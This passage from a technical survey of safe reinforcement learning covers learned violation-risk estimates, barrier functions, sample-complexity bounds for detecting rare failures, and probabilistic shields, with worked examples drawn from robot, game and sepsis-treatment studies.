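Eisele and colleagues tested their method on pole balancing with a distant goal and on a walking robot with 17 state variables. The method had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures than the baselines, with at most one per run on the pole task. These counts exclude failures during initial data collection, which ran without safety constraints for 30,000 steps on the pole task and four million on the walker. The baselines had the same number of steps before counting began, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But a robot without such data would have to collect it first, and could fall many times while doing so.

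## Learning the risk directly from experience in large state spaces

An agent that observes a screen image or dozens of sensor readings can train a neural network to predict the risk directly from its own runs. The network outputs a single number, whereas a learned model has to predict the whole next state. The agent can train the network as a classifier, on past states labelled by whether a violation followed, or recursively, by basing the estimate for each state on the estimate for the next.

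### Classifying the states before a catastrophe

Lipton and colleagues wanted to stop agents from forgetting about catastrophes. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(s, a) from stored steps. As the policy improves, catastrophes make up an ever smaller share of the training data, and the network forgets what it had learned about them. The agent then returns to dangerous states and has to relearn to avoid them through new catastrophes.

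They built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show this. A player on a hill has a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right each turn, with random noise of about the same size. The reward is the position, so it increases up the hill, but a player who goes past either end falls off. A DQN soon learns to avoid the fall. With more training, it collapses to a policy that moves right from every position.

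Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network F(s), the fear model, alongside the DQN:

1. After a catastrophe, the program puts the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the run into a safe buffer. The number k is called the fear radius.
2. After each turn, it trains F on a batch drawn half from each buffer, with label 1 for danger and 0 for safe.
3. It trains the DQN towards the target r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), written here without discounting, as in the paper. If the run ends at s′, the target is r − λ.

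The fear factor λ starts at zero and rises to its full value over a set number of steps, which made training more stable. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can store them all.

The penalty changes which policy is best, so Lipton and colleagues bound the resulting loss in reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone. Its penalties then average at most λε per step. The policy that maximises the penalised reward scores at least as high on that reward, so its average original reward is at most λε below the optimum. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 2.5%, because λε is then 1, the full range of the reward. The bound also doesn't limit the number of catastrophes.

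The experiments compared intrinsic fear with a plain DQN. In the three Atari games, each lost life counted as a catastrophe.

| Environment | Fear radius | Fear factor | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | 40 | no catastrophes after the first 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | 20 | – | far better than the DQN |
| Seaquest | 5 | 0.5 | higher reward, similar catastrophe rate |
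| Asteroids | 5 | 0.5 | higher reward, fewer catastrophes |
| Freeway | 5 | 0.5 | learned to score, while the DQN earned nothing |

In Freeway, a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road, and a DQN exploring at random never got across in the time allowed. The fear penalty gave the agent something to learn from before its first success. In Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent traded lives for points. This is plausible because, if fear is active only within the radius, five steps at 0.5 each and the loss itself subtract at most 3 from its reward, so the agent will take any risk that earns it more than that.

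The radius mattered in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. With a short radius, some runs went well for millions of steps and others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model's output was above zero for exactly the five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain danger. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often, without a fear model, and found no improvement. So replaying catastrophes was apparently not enough, and the agent also needed a warning in the states before them.

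### A classifier that needs no safe examples

A state that was followed by no catastrophe may still be dangerous, because the agent may just have been lucky. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* therefore labels nothing as safe. Its method, RPT, trains a classifier C(s, a) to distinguish state-action pairs that led to violations from pairs drawn from all runs. If the risky pairs are weighted by the overall probability of a violation, the ideal output for a pair with risk ρ is

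C = ρ / (1 + ρ), so that ρ = C / (1 − C).

A risk of 0.1 gives C = 0.09 and a certain violation gives C = 0.5, so the program limits the output to 0.5.

RPT subtracts λ times the predicted risk from the reward at every step, without a refund. It also ends a run when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold η, which was 0.9 in the experiments. The paper derives how large λ must be for the best run that ends in a violation to score less than the worst safe run of the same length:

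λ > (1 − γ^H)(r_max − r_min) / ( η · γ^T · (1 − γ^(H−T)) ).

H is the number of steps before the violation, and T is the number of steps before the predicted risk reaches η. To calculate T, the paper assumes the risk rises linearly from its starting value to 1. The table gives the bound for γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a starting risk of zero.

| H | η | T | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
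| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 18 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 27 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 450 | 257 |

Like the bound for a late penalty, the bound grows with the delay, because it does not count any penalty before the risk reaches η. RPT raises λ during training whenever the length of a new unsafe run requires a higher value.

Real risks need not rise linearly. On the ledge, the risk stays at 0.1 until the agent slips, then jumps to 1. The derivation also assumes that safe runs incur no penalty, but nine in ten trips along the ledge are safe even though they pass through a risky state.

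The published algorithm is also narrower than the theory because it stores only the last state and action before each violation as a risky example. It can warn earlier only if the network treats earlier states as similar to the stored ones. This may work for a robot that tips over gradually. On the ledge, the stored examples would all come from D, and nothing would mark L as risky.

### Estimating the risk from the next state

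A recursive safety critic needs no fixed radius. Ganai and colleagues train a network p(s) with the update

p(s) ← 1 if s is a violation, and γ · p(s′) otherwise,

where s′ is the state that followed. The network averages over the next states in its data, so with γ = 1 the true policy risk would satisfy the update. The critic can also learn from a run that has not finished, because p(s′) stands in for the rest of it.

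The discount factor makes the learning converge, but p is then a discounted risk and no longer a probability. A certain violation n steps away scores γⁿ:

| Steps to a certain violation | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 | almost 0 | 0.007 | 0.61 |

In the version of the ledge example where the agent falls from D with probability 0.001 per step, a γ of 0.99 gives the doomed state D a score of 0.09 instead of 1, and L a score of 0.009 instead of 0.1. A penalty of λ times the score would be about eleven times too small in both states.

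Ganai and colleagues do not subtract p from the reward. Their method, RESPO, uses it to weight two objectives. Where V is the expected return, V_c the expected discounted cost and λ a learned multiplier, the policy minimises

(1 − p) · (−V + λV_c) + p · V_c.

This is ordinary constrained learning where p is near 0, but where p is near 1 the agent ignores the reward and only tries to reduce the cost. Discounting weakens this switch. In a doomed state 100 steps from the violation, p is 0.37, so the reward still has a weight of 0.63.

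The critic p should reflect the risk of the safest policy, but it learns from the current one. RESPO therefore updates p more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to become safer. It updates λ more slowly still. When Ganai and colleagues made p learn faster, it settled on the risk of a policy that was still poor. When they made p learn more slowly, λ could become very large in the meantime. Both changes produced overcautious agents with low rewards.

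With the intended learning rates, RESPO had the best balance of reward and cost in simulated tasks with up to 76 observed variables. In one Safety Gym task, a competing method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. A standard Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward, so the risk estimate seems to have helped the agent avoid violations while still earning reward.

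### Learning risk from hospital records

Discounting is unnecessary when every run ends, as a stay in intensive care does. In their work on medical dead-ends, Fatemi and colleagues gave a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with γ = 1. The optimal value of a treatment is then minus the lowest achievable probability of death after it. They trained a second network, with a reward of +1 for discharge, to estimate the highest achievable probability of recovery. With perfect estimates the two probabilities would add up to 1, so the second network can be used to check the first.

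The data came from 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Each record had 44 measured variables in four-hour blocks. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. Since deaths were rare, each training batch of 64 steps included two drawn from the final steps of patients who died.

The estimated risk of death in a dead-end should in theory be 1, but Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag when the first network estimated the risk at 25% or more and the second estimated the chance of recovery at 75% or less. They chose these thresholds to limit both false alarms and missed cases. To flag a patient's condition, they used the median estimate over the 25 treatments, because the best estimate might be the result of an error. A flag therefore means that the typical treatment looks bad, which does not imply that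 no treatment can help.

On patients held back from training, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It also judged that 2.7% of non-survivors had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Survivors far outnumbered non-survivors in the test group (2,660 to 282), so if the 2.7% and 0.2% rates applied to the whole group, the method would flag about eight patients correctly and five falsely.

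Red flags that lasted were more informative. About a third of non-survivors had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, when other treatments had higher estimated values than the ones given. This suggests some deaths were avoidable, but the records cannot show what another treatment would have done. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on another hospital's data, and they warn against reading a red flag as proof of a dead-end.

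### Keeping the score close to a true probability

Recent work tries to remove the distortion that discounting causes. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. They estimate the probability of success, which discounting also shrinks. If the agent always succeeds after 100 steps, its discounted score is 0.37 instead of 1. They divide the score by a compensation factor,

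E[ γ^T | success ],

where T is the time taken to reach the goal. A separate network learns this factor from successful runs. In the example it is also 0.37, so the corrected score is 1.

In a small grid world, the correction brought the estimates much closer to the true probabilities. In larger control tasks, it lowered the cost while the agent still reached the goal often enough. Without it, the agent underestimated its chances of success and put too much effort into raising them. The uncorrected value is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the probability of success if it is computed exactly, but the corrected value is an estimate without this guarantee.

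Such a correction matters more for a risk critic, because underestimating the chance of violation is dangerous, whereas underestimating the chance of success is cautious. The same arithmetic would work. In the slow version of the ledge, L has a discounted risk of 0.0089, and γ^T averages 0.089 over the runs that fall, so dividing the first by the second gives the true risk of 0.1. However, the factor would have to be estimated from runs with violations, which a good agent rarely has, and dividing by a small estimate magnifies its errors.

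Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, drop the discount factor altogether. They consider tasks that never end, where the risk over unlimited time is often 1 in every state and so cannot distinguish one state from another. Under a fixed policy, the probability of staying safe for t steps usually approaches

c · φ(s) · gᵗ,

where c is a constant. The number g is the same for every state and shows how fast safety decays under the policy. The function φ(s) shows how safe one state is relative to another. In mathematical terms, g and φ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operator that gives the expected value at the next step.

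Suppose a robot patrols a corridor with an edge. From the corridor, it moves to the edge with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stays. From the edge, it returns to the corridor with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.4 and falls with probability 0.1. Then g is 0.985, and φ is 1 in the corridor and 0.854 at the edge. The chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.235 from the corridor and 0.201 from the edge, or 0.854 times as high. The risk of falling over an unlimited horizon is 1 from both.

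To learn these quantities for states and actions, the program adjusts a network ψ(s, a) and the number g until ψ(s′, a′) equals g · ψ(s, a) on average, with ψ set to zero after a violation. It also keeps the largest value of ψ near 1, because otherwise ψ = 0 everywhere would be a solution. In four simulated control tasks, policies trained with a minimum value for g balanced reward and safety better than those trained with RESPO.

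A penalty based on φ or ψ reflects only how safe a state is relative to others. The edge would score 0.854 times as much as the corridor even if g were much closer to 1, as long as their relative safety stayed the same. Approximating the probability of a violation within a chosen time requires both g and φ.

Another way to avoid discounting is to fix the horizon. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for the next H steps. They use it to correct actions, but its output could also serve as a penalty. During training, they still give an unsafe example less weight the longer the fall takes to come, reasoning that labels far from the fall are less reliable.

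Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and tested it with stronger pushes and on uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. Shorter horizons missed falls that developed over several steps. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. Lengthening the warning helped in the Cart-Pole experiment because the radius had been too short, but the 50-step result shows that a warning can also be too long.

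### Survival that goes missing from the score

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found the opposite error, in which the learner ignores how soon a violation comes. They study contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns which future states tend to follow from an action, and the agent chooses actions that tend to lead to its goal. For each stored step, the program picks a later state from the same run and treats it as a goal the agent reached.

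If the run ended in a fall, the program can pick only from the states before the fall. Suppose one action leads to ten more states and then a fall, while another leads to a thousand. The program gives both futures a total weight of 1. With γ = 0.99, the correct weight of a future with L states is

1 − γ^L,

which Li and colleagues call the survival mass. It is about 0.10 for the first action and nearly 1 for the second, so the method overrates the goals reached just before the fall by a factor of about ten. Early in training, when most runs end in falls, this can teach the agent to repeat them.

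If a run is stopped at random with probability 1 − γ at each step, the expected survival mass, Z, is the probability that this stop comes before any violation. So 1 − Z is the discounted risk, apart from a shift of one step. With γ = 0.99, a discounted risk of 0.37 is therefore a true probability of violation, but for a task of random length that lasts 100 steps on average.

Safe-CRL trains a small network to estimate Z. For each stored step, it draws a random horizon from this clock and labels the step by whether the agent survived that long. It then adds log Z to the score of each action. The resulting penalty is almost zero when Z is near 1, is 2.3 when Z = 0.10, and grows without limit as Z approaches zero. The theory sets the weight of this term at 1, so the designer does not have to choose λ. A second correction gives short futures less weight in training the main network.

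The table shows results for a simulated humanoid that had to walk to a goal. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps.

| Version | Steps at the goal | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.8 | 113.9 |
| Short futures weighted less | 28.3 | 146.1 |
| log Z added to the score | 288.7 | 397.0 |
| Both | 297.0 | 413.4 |

Most of the improvement came from adding log Z. Li and colleagues found that Safe-CRL increased the average survival time and the time at the goal in all 12 tasks. The share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal rose in seven tasks and fell in five, so on some tasks the agent apparently became more cautious about setting out. The estimate of Z is slightly optimistic because the program counts a run as safe if the time limit stops it before the sampled horizon.

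### How a learned risk estimate goes wrong

**Violations are rare.** If 1% of the examples are dangerous, a network that calls every state safe is right 99% of the time. Intrinsic fear avoids this by drawing half of each batch from the danger buffer, but then its output is no longer a probability. Suppose an agent always takes the original ledge, the radius covers the whole fall, and all states on harmless trips count as safe. L makes up a quarter of the dangerous examples and half of the safe ones, so the ideal fear score for L is

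0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33,

although its risk is 0.1. If a share b of all states is dangerous, the true risk can be recovered from the score F as

bF / ( bF + (1 − b)(1 − F) ).

Here b is 0.18, and the formula gives 0.1. Ju and colleagues also draw a fixed share of each batch from unsafe examples, so a threshold on their critic's output needs the same care.

The labels depend on the policy. Suppose the agent now takes the ledge on only one trip in ten. Most safe examples then come from the road, and L's share of them falls from 50% to about 5%. The fear score for L rises from 0.33 to 0.85, although the ledge is no riskier than before.

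Old labels can also be wrong for the current policy. If an early policy often fell from a state that the agent can now handle, the danger buffer still contains those falls. Deleting them would bring back the forgetting that the buffer was meant to prevent. Ju and colleagues keep old failures for the same reason.

A recursive critic can handle this conflict better because it can reuse an old step without assuming that the rest of the old run would happen again. It uses its estimate for the action the current policy would take next. Jang and colleagues train their critic this way. The advantage disappears if the data contain no examples of what the new action leads to.

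**The network may make confident predictions about states absent from its training data.** Jang and colleagues trained a critic on recordings of a robot arm that picked up a bowl of almonds and poured them into a pan, with 150 successes and 203 failures. At each step, the program generated 50 possible actions and ranked them by predicted safety. Higher-ranked actions were generally safer, but the tenth-ranked action worked best, and always taking the top-ranked one was less safe than its rank suggested. Jang and colleagues explain that the top action is more likely to be unlike anything in the data. Each setting had only 20 trials, too few to make the exact ranks meaningful, but choosing the action with the lowest predicted risk does tend to select actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

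Ju and colleagues train several critics and average only the most pessimistic ones. The critics disagreed more in unfamiliar situations, and in the run shown in the paper, the combined safety estimate dropped sharply when the critics disagreed. This helps only where the critics disagree, and critics trained on the same runs may all make the same mistake. Fatemi and colleagues' method has a similar problem, because deep Q-learning tends to overestimate values, and a value that is too high means an estimated risk of death that is too low.

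**The penalty keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct its risk estimate.** Suppose the ledge has a slip probability of only 0.01, but after one early fall the agent puts the risk of L at 0.5. With λ = 20 and each risk counted once, the ledge is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7, more than the 8 for the road. The agent values the ledge at about 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so it takes the road and never makes the harmless trips that would lower the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the agent keeps visiting the state until a violation corrects the error.

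Learned risk estimates therefore tend to keep false alarms and to correct missed dangers through actual violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* ends a run when the predicted risk exceeds 0.9, which strengthens this tendency because the agent never finds out whether the violation would have happened. Occasional exploration would reveal the false alarms but would also cause some of the violations the penalty is meant to prevent.

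### Checking the policy network instead

Some of these problems arise because the risk network needs violations to learn from. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty that doesn't require a risk network. The designer writes rules that link what the agent observes to what it may do, such as "if an obstacle is close ahead, do not drive forward". The program then examines the policy network and measures how far it breaks these rules in the region around an unsafe state.

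For example, if the network would drive forward on 30% of the observations in that region, the violation measure is 0.3. The agent receives this number as a penalty, which also covers situations near the unsafe state that the agent has not experienced. In standard benchmarks and in robot navigation without a map, agents trained with this penalty performed better than those trained with other safe learning methods and visited significantly fewer unsafe states.

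The measure is the share of nearby situations in which the current policy would choose a forbidden action, whereas violation risk is the probability that a violation follows later. The measure also depends on the designer knowing which actions are wrong. If a car is already going too fast to stop, a rule about obstacles directly ahead applies too late, so the designer would need a rule that takes speed into account.

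## How much experience a risk estimate needs

An agent that always takes the ledge slips about once in ten trips, so it soon has good evidence of the risk. Most risks that matter to engineers are far smaller. A single violation proves that such a risk exists, but an agent can't rule it out by completing any number of safe trials.

### What a safe record proves

If each trial independently ends in a violation with probability p, the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the risk after n safe trials. At that confidence level, 1,000 safe trials rule out only risks above about 0.003. An agent with a true risk of 0.001 still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a violation.

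| Risk per trial | Average trials until the first violation | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one | Trials to estimate the risk to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 3,500 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 384,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 3 million | 384 million |

The figures in the last column are for 95% confidence. They are much larger because an accurate estimate of a small risk takes nearly 400 violations, while a yes-or-no label takes only one. Subtracting λρ(s) from the reward requires the size of the risk, so this kind of penalty needs far more experience than a label does.

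The limit of 3/n also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so safe runs by earlier versions are weak evidence about the present one. Evidence about what a single action does in a single state stays valid, because the transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, but it must be collected separately for every state-action pair.

### The barrier function

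Castellano and colleagues build a learning algorithm on the yes-or-no label. Besides the reward, their agent receives a damage signal D at every step, which is 1 if the step caused damage and 0 otherwise. They convert it to log(1 − D), which is 0 for a harmless step and −∞ for a damaging one, and add up the results:

B_π(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D₁) + log(1 − D₂) + … | start in s with action a, then follow π ].

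Any positive probability of damage makes this expectation −∞, so the barrier function B_π has only two values, 0 and −∞. Under the safest policy, it is written B\* and equals 0 if the minimal risk of the state and action is zero, and −∞ otherwise. In the ledge example, B\* is 0 for the road and −∞ for the ledge at S and for the only actions at L and D.

In an expectation with infinite terms, a violation that cannot happen contributes zero times infinity, which needs a definition. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of the work, defines the barrier as the limit as a penalty λ grows without bound. An impossible violation then contributes 0 for every λ, while a possible one contributes an amount that falls to −∞. The paper proves that B_π(s, a) is 0 exactly when the probability of damage under π is 0.

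The barrier is thus an infinite penalty, and like any other it gives the agent no guidance if every policy carries some risk.

B\* satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates each value to those of the possible next states:

B\*(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B\*(s′, a′) ].

The barrier does not depend on the reward, which Castellano and colleagues call a separation principle. If rewards are bounded and discounted, adding the barrier to the reward makes an action's value −∞ where the barrier is −∞ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The agent can learn which actions are safe before it has a task and reuse the result for several tasks, and there is no λ to tune.

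The agent starts with B = 0 everywhere, so it presumes that every action is safe. After each step from s to s′ with damage d, it updates

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

The rule has no step size and takes no average, so a single −∞ outcome permanently sets an estimate to −∞. On the ledge, the first fall marks D with −∞, the next slip marks L, and the ledge trip after that marks the choice of the ledge at S. This takes about twenty trips and two falls, the same as ordinary temporal-difference learning needs before a fall first affects its estimate at S. After that, the agent never takes the ledge again, whereas the ordinary learner may have lowered its estimate only slightly.

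Permanently marking actions as unsafe is a drawback if the damage signal is unreliable. One false reading rules out a harmless action for good, and the mark can then spread to actions that lead to the state where that action was available.

Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that some violations during training are unavoidable. The agent has no model, and every −∞ in its table traces back to damage it observed. An agent that refused to risk any damage could not tell harmless actions from dangerous ones.

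### The bound on expected queries

The simplest version of the algorithm picks a random state-action pair that it has not yet marked, samples one step from it, and updates B. Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples until it has marked every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) · |S||A| / ρ · log(|S||A| + 1).

Here |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs, ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and L is the lag, a measure of how many steps may pass before damage shows. With 1,000 pairs, ρ = 0.01 and L = 5, the bound is about 4.1 million samples. To be 95% sure it has found every unsafe pair, the agent needs up to four times as many samples.

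The proof divides the unsafe states into layers. The first layer contains the states where every action may cause damage immediately, the second contains those where every action may lead to the first layer, and so on. The elimination procedure for a known model removes one of these layers per round, and the lag L is the number of rounds. In the ledge example, state D is the first layer and state L is the second, so the lag is 2.

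The proof then treats each layer, and finally the unsafe actions in the remaining states, as a set of faulty slot machines, each of which shows its fault with probability at least ρ when played. When k faulty machines remain, a random draw exposes one with probability at least kρ/(|S||A|). The waiting times grow as fewer faulty machines remain, and adding them up gives the logarithm.

The bound is loose. The ledge example has five state-action pairs where the run continues, and its smallest probability is 0.1, so the formula gives 269 samples, but the true average is 53. Marking D takes ten samples on average, because one draw in five picks D and only half of those steps end in a fall. Marking L then takes another 40, and marking the ledge at S takes three more.

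The same formula bounds the exposure, which counts every sample from an unsafe pair, including those that did no harm. On the ledge, an average of 6 of the first 10 samples, 20 of the next 40 and 1 of the last 3 come from unsafe pairs, so the average exposure is 27. Only one of these samples is a fall, because the algorithm never samples D again after the first fall.

This low count depends on being able to sample any pair at will, which usually requires a simulator. A real agent can return to D only by slipping again, and it then falls a second time.

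The algorithm also does not detect when it has finished. After a million samples without new damage, the table may be complete, or it may lack a pair whose fault is very rare. An engineer can use the bound as a stopping rule only if they know ρ or a lower limit on it, and no finite amount of experience can provide either.

Castellano and colleagues argue that finding the safe actions takes far fewer samples than finding a nearly optimal policy. Finding a policy with an error of ε takes on the order of 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per state-action pair. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 this is 100 million, compared with 600 for (L + 1)/ρ in the example above, ignoring constants and logarithms in both. The advantage disappears if ρ is below roughly one in 17 million.

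They tested the barrier on a simulated robot that moved at constant speed in a square room with an obstacle. They divided its positions, headings and steering commands into 28,224 state-action pairs and trained the barrier for two million episodes from random starting points. A Q-learning agent with this barrier then reached a goal in all 100 test runs at every stage of training. An ordinary Q-learner succeeded in only 49 of 100 runs after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. These episode counts don't include the two million used to train the barrier.

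The agent with the barrier also kept further from the obstacle. This may be partly because each grid cell covers many positions, and a collision from one of them marks the whole cell.

### Learning the possible transitions first

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, store the observed transitions instead of only a mark. They also allow a run to contain a fixed number of damaging steps. The minimal budget k\*(s, a) is the smallest number that guarantees the agent can stay within its allowance:

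k\*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of ( damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k\*(s′, a′) ),

where the damage is 1 if the step can cause damage and 0 otherwise. On the ledge, k\* is 1 for the ledge and 0 for the road. The agent may take an action only if its remaining allowance is at least k\*.

Like the searches for a known model, the formula needs no transition probabilities. If every non-zero probability is at least μ, the agent finds all the transitions with probability at least 1 − δ by sampling each pair N times, where

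N ≥ (1/μ) · log( 2|S|²|A| / δ ).

This applies the 3/n rule to many events at once. For one event and δ = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 1/δ is about 3. With 250 states and four actions, there are up to 500,000 combinations of transition and damage to check, so the logarithm becomes that of 500,000/δ, which is about 16. If μ is 0.01, each state-action pair needs about 1,600 samples, and all 1,000 pairs need 1.6 million.

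This is well below the roughly 17 million that the barrier's bound requires for the same confidence. The agent needs to see each transition only once and can then calculate the risk for earlier states. But the method samples every pair equally often, so a pair that causes damage half the time would cause it about 800 times, while the barrier learner would stop trying that pair after the first damage.

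### Testing for a tolerated risk

For slot machines with a small tolerated risk, Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test, which updates its evidence after every pull. The designer chooses the tolerated risk μ, a margin ε and an error rate α. The test compares how likely the observed results are if the risk is μ with how likely they are if it is μ − ε.

Suppose μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05. The score starts at zero. Each pull that causes damage adds log(0.1/0.05) = 0.69, and each harmless pull subtracts log(0.95/0.9) = 0.054. The agent discards the machine once the score reaches log(1/α) = 3.0, which takes at least five damaging pulls.

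A machine with a risk above 0.1 will eventually fail the test, after at most 146 pulls on average. A machine with a risk of 0.05 or less has at most a 5% chance of ever failing it. The test gives no guarantee for machines between those two values. A wider margin or a higher α finds unsafe machines sooner, but a wider margin leaves more machines in the uncertain range, and a higher α discards more safe ones.

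With μ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0005, the average rises to at most about 15,500 pulls. In both cases, a machine just above the limit causes about 15 accidents before the agent discards it. The test also never classifies a machine as safe, so the original asymmetry remains.

The test applies to single decisions. For longer tasks, the relaxed version limits the number of damaging steps in a run, as the minimal budget does, but not the probability of damage.

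### Bounding the violations instead of the time

The bounds so far grow without limit as the probability of the rarest transition approaches zero. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* avoids this by bounding the total violation during learning. Each state has an unknown cost between 0 and 1, which the agent observes with noise. The violation at a step is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold τ. Safe steps count as zero, so they cannot offset unsafe ones.

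The only safety assumption is that some policy from the starting state never enters an unsafe state. The agent does not know that policy or any safe action. The algorithm, SUCBVI, starts with an empty list of next states for every action and adds each next state when it first occurs. It treats a state as safe until it has strong evidence that the state is unsafe. Before each episode, it searches backwards through its lists for states that could lead to an unsafe one, then picks the best policy that avoids them.

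With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total, the violation is at most of the order of

√(ST) + S²AH²,

leaving out logarithms. The second term comes from surprises. A transition can surprise the agent only once, because afterwards it is on the list. There are at most S²AH transitions if each step of the episode has its own list, and one surprise can spoil at most the H steps of an episode.

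This bound does not contain ρ. A transition with a probability of one in a billion may remain undiscovered for billions of steps, but it can be new to the agent only once. An agent can therefore commit few violations in total without ever knowing the full risk. The worst case is still large. With 250 states, four actions and episodes of 50 steps, the second term is 625 million.

The first term comes from the noise. If a state's cost exceeds the threshold by g, the agent needs on the order of 1/g² visits to detect this, and each visit adds g to the total violation, so the state contributes about 1/g. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount, this term stops growing with T. Otherwise √(ST) is the best possible order, because any algorithm that keeps its loss of reward reasonably low must incur that much violation in some environment.

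In states where SUCBVI estimates that no action is perfectly safe, it ignores the costs and maximises reward, so it would treat a risk of 0.001 and a risk of 0.5 alike. An unexpected event can put the agent in such a state.

### Beliefs about the risk

An agent can avoid many early violations if it can recognise a hazard before touching it. In *Risk-Aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2022), the agent can see which states within a few steps are unsafe, so it only has to learn how its actions move it. The longer 2023 version contains the bridge experiments described earlier.

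For each state and action, Mitta and colleagues keep a count for every possible next state and estimate that state's probability by dividing its count by the total. The starting counts are the prior. The uninformative prior has a count of 1 for each of five outcomes, so each has a probability of 20%. The accurate prior has a count of 96 for the intended direction and 1 for each of the others, as if the agent had already made 95 successful moves.

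An agent with the uninformative prior can reach the same belief by making 95 successful moves. It then estimates a 1% chance of a slip in one particular direction, but its upper limit at 90% confidence is still 4%. To bring the limit down to 1%, it needs about 395 moves without such a slip. With an exact calculation from the same belief, about 225 moves would be enough. The method needs more moves because it uses Cantelli's inequality, which takes only the mean and variance, so its limit must hold for every distribution with that mean and variance.

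The bridge grid had 2,000 state-action pairs, and the agent learned about each one separately, which helps explain why it did so badly without prior information. If the designer knew that the floor was equally slippery everywhere, the agent could pool its experience and learn much faster.

A cautious prior can also stop the agent from making progress. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agent with the weak prior and a risk limit of 0.01 crossed the bridge in only 17.6 of 500 episodes on average. Raising the limit to 0.33 increased crossings to 444.7 and failures from 14.5 to 38.9.

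The confidence limit describes the agent's belief, so it can be badly wrong if the prior is overconfident. Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true risk, but only if the agent keeps visiting every reachable state-action pair, and the filter is meant to prevent some of those visits.

### Known transitions, unknown probabilities

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows every possible transition and every unsafe state, but none of the probabilities. The engineer could therefore compute the whole barrier function before the agent takes a step, and only the size of each risk would remain to be learned.

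One method counts transitions during ordinary training and uses the counts to compute an interval for each transition probability. Every 1,000 episodes it recomputes a shield, which allows an action if its minimal violation risk over the next h steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

A robust shield uses the worst probabilities in the intervals, and an optimistic one uses the best. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

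The robust shield may block an action only because the agent has never tried it, which prevents the agent from learning whether the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random among all actions. Without these steps, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. Robust shields were also not always safer. In a collision-avoidance task, the agent found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it on that route because the alternatives were less certain.

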